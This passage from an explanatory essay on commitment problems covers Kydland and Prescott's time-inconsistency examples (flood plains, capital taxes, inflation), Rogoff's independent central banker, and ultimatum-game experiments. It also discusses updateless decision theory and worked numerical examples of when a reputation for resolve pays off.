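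Reading the theories as advice about commitment settles much of the argument, but they still disagree about what B should do if he had never thought about punishment before A cheated him. On Schwarz's view, he should let her go because he has made no commitment to punish her. On Wei Dai's view, he should punish her because her prediction depended on how he would decide in this situation, whether or not he had planned for it. The disagreement matters only if A could predict a decision that B had not yet considered, as an acquaintance who knew his character might.

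### Flood plains

Governments face the same problem when the public can predict them. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody lived. If people build houses there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

The numbers from the cheating game fit this case. Suppose that living on the plain is worth 2 to the settlers if the government protects them and −2 if it doesn't. The government loses 2 by building dams and 3 by leaving the settlers to the floods. A government that re-optimises will always build the dams once people have settled. A government that would refuse to build them does better on average if the public predicts its response correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. Kydland and Prescott likewise note that people don't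 have to predict policy perfectly for the problem to arise.

The settlers aren't cheating, and the government may want only what is best for them. A more compassionate government is easier to predict because it finds it harder to leave people unprotected from floods.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes the same problem with capital taxes. People decide how much to save before the government sets the tax. Once they have saved, a tax on their capital can't discourage that saving, so a government that needs a lot of revenue will take all the income from capital before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise all its money from wages, which leaves everyone worse off than if it could have promised a moderate tax on capital. Patents are a milder example. Once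 an invention exists, it would be efficient to let everybody use it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. The law takes away the settlers' move, so the officials don't have to be resolute. A rule for the government's own response doesn't have to be rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule of never giving flood relief from a rule that sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances. The second is a complete plan, so a government that follows it can still react to what it sees.

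### Inflation

Inflation is Kydland and Prescott's best-known example. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. If inflation is what they expected, unemployment stays at its natural rate.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 per cent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants zero inflation and 4 per cent unemployment. Its loss is half the square of the gap between actual unemployment and 4 per cent, plus half the square of inflation.

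| Inflation the public expects | What the government does | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps inflation at 0% | 6% | 2 |
| 0% | Re-optimises and chooses 1% | 5% | 1 |
| 2% | Re-optimises and chooses 2% | 6% | 4 |
| 2% | Keeps inflation at 0% anyway | 8% | 8 |

If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the government does best to break it and choose 1 per cent. A public that expects 1 per cent faces a government that prefers 1.5, and so on. Expectations and policy agree only at 2 per cent, where an extra point of inflation would no longer be worth its cost. Unemployment is then exactly what it would have been with stable prices, and the loss is twice as large. The Academy gives the general formula:

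inflation = α(1 − k)u\* ÷ γ

Here u\* is the natural rate of unemployment, ku\* is the rate the government aims for, α is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment, and γ is the weight the government puts on inflation. In the example, (1 − k)u\* is 2, and α and γ are both 1. A government that cares more about unemployment gets more inflation and no extra jobs.

The last row of the table shows why a reputation for restraint is hard to acquire. Suppose the public expects inflation of 0 per cent if it thinks the government keeps its promises and 2 per cent if it doesn't, and judges correctly with probability q. A government that always keeps inflation at zero has an average loss of 2q + 8(1 − q), and one that re-optimises has an average loss of 4q + (1 − q). Keeping the promise is therefore better only if q is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

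Kydland and Prescott suggested laws that delay the effect of a policy decision. By the time the policy takes effect, people have adjusted their expectations, so it can't surprise them. A simple rule, such as a fixed rate of inflation, prevents the government from responding to unforeseen shocks. Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's γ is 4 instead of 1, inflation falls to 0.5 per cent, and the public's loss falls from 4 to about 2.1. The banker still re-optimises every time but has different tastes, like the chain-store owner who enjoys price wars.

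New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. The Academy reports that studies across countries and over time support the idea that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment.

### The ultimatum game

People who turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game behave like punishers. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Once the offer is made, any amount is better for the responder than nothing, so under backward induction the responder accepts every positive offer and the proposer offers the smallest one possible. But any division can occur in a Nash equilibrium, because the responder could plan to reject any offer below their share in that division.

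Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that inexperienced proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and 7 of 21 offered an equal split. A week later the average offer was 32 per cent, only two proposers offered an equal split, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

Thousands of later experiments have confirmed the pattern. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent and that responders almost always accept this. Acceptance rates fall as offers shrink and quickly approach zero below 20 per cent. Because low offers are often rejected, proposers earn most by offering about 40 or 50 per cent. Offers are lower when people feel that proposers have earned their position. In experiments where participants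 bid for the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and offered about a third of the money.

Backward induction hasn't generally predicted behaviour well in longer bargaining games either. In one early experiment, a responder who rejected an offer could make a counter-offer, but only over a quarter of the original sum. Binmore and colleagues concluded that backward induction was a reasonable prediction there after a little learning, but most later experiments contradicted this. One of them recorded which figures people looked at on a screen. Proposers often hadn't checked how much money would be left in later rounds, so they could not have been reasoning backwards from it.

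These results would not have surprised Selten, who doubted that people would follow backward induction in the chain-store game. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked wrote that he never expected subgame perfection to predict behaviour in the laboratory, and that he encouraged Güth to run the ultimatum experiment to show that it would not. But Güth attributes the experiment to his own interest in fairness and to a 1977 workshop that offered him 1,000 German marks to run one. He mentions Selten mainly as the reason he was familiar with experiments.

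Rejections are weak evidence that people are resolute or updateless. Güth and Kocher conclude that responders compare their share with the proposer's and become frustrated if it is much smaller. A responder who cares about more than his own money may prefer getting nothing to accepting $1 while the other person takes $9. If so, rejecting is his best choice at that moment, and he isn't carrying out a plan against his own wishes.

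The updateless argument also doesn't fit the experiment well. Suppose the proposer offers $5 to someone she takes for a rejecter and $1 to anyone else, and judges correctly with probability q. A rejecter expects 5q dollars and an accepter expects 5 − 4q, so being a rejecter is better if q is above 5/9. But in an anonymous experiment she knows only how people behave in general, so a responder can't improve his own offer by being a rejecter. Responders benefit as a group from having many rejecters among them, but each would earn more money by accepting.

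A responder who can influence the proposer through her prediction of his response still has to decide how harsh to be. If he rejects everything below $5, he gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that $4 is fair. Yudkowsky suggested accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if he accepts, so he accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. Her average is then just under the $5 she would get from an equal split.

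| Offer | Highest chance of accepting | Responder's average | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | $5.00 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | $5.00 |

This is much more lenient than what people do in experiments, where offers of $1 almost always fail. It also removes much of the reason to race. A proposer who commits to offering $4 whatever happens gains nothing by it, and the responder still gets something from her most of the time. But the rule doesn't specify what is fair, so if both players think they deserve $6, they will sometimes fail to agree. The responder also needs to know how much the proposer stands to gain, and he still needs to commit to the rule, because whenever the random draw requires him to reject $4, he would rather take it.

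In Hanson's game, B can deter A in the same way by punishing slightly more than half the time, because she gains 2 if he lets her go and loses 2 if he punishes. This reduces his average loss when she misjudges him from 3 to 2.5, and the disposition benefits him if she predicts correctly more than about 56 per cent of the time.
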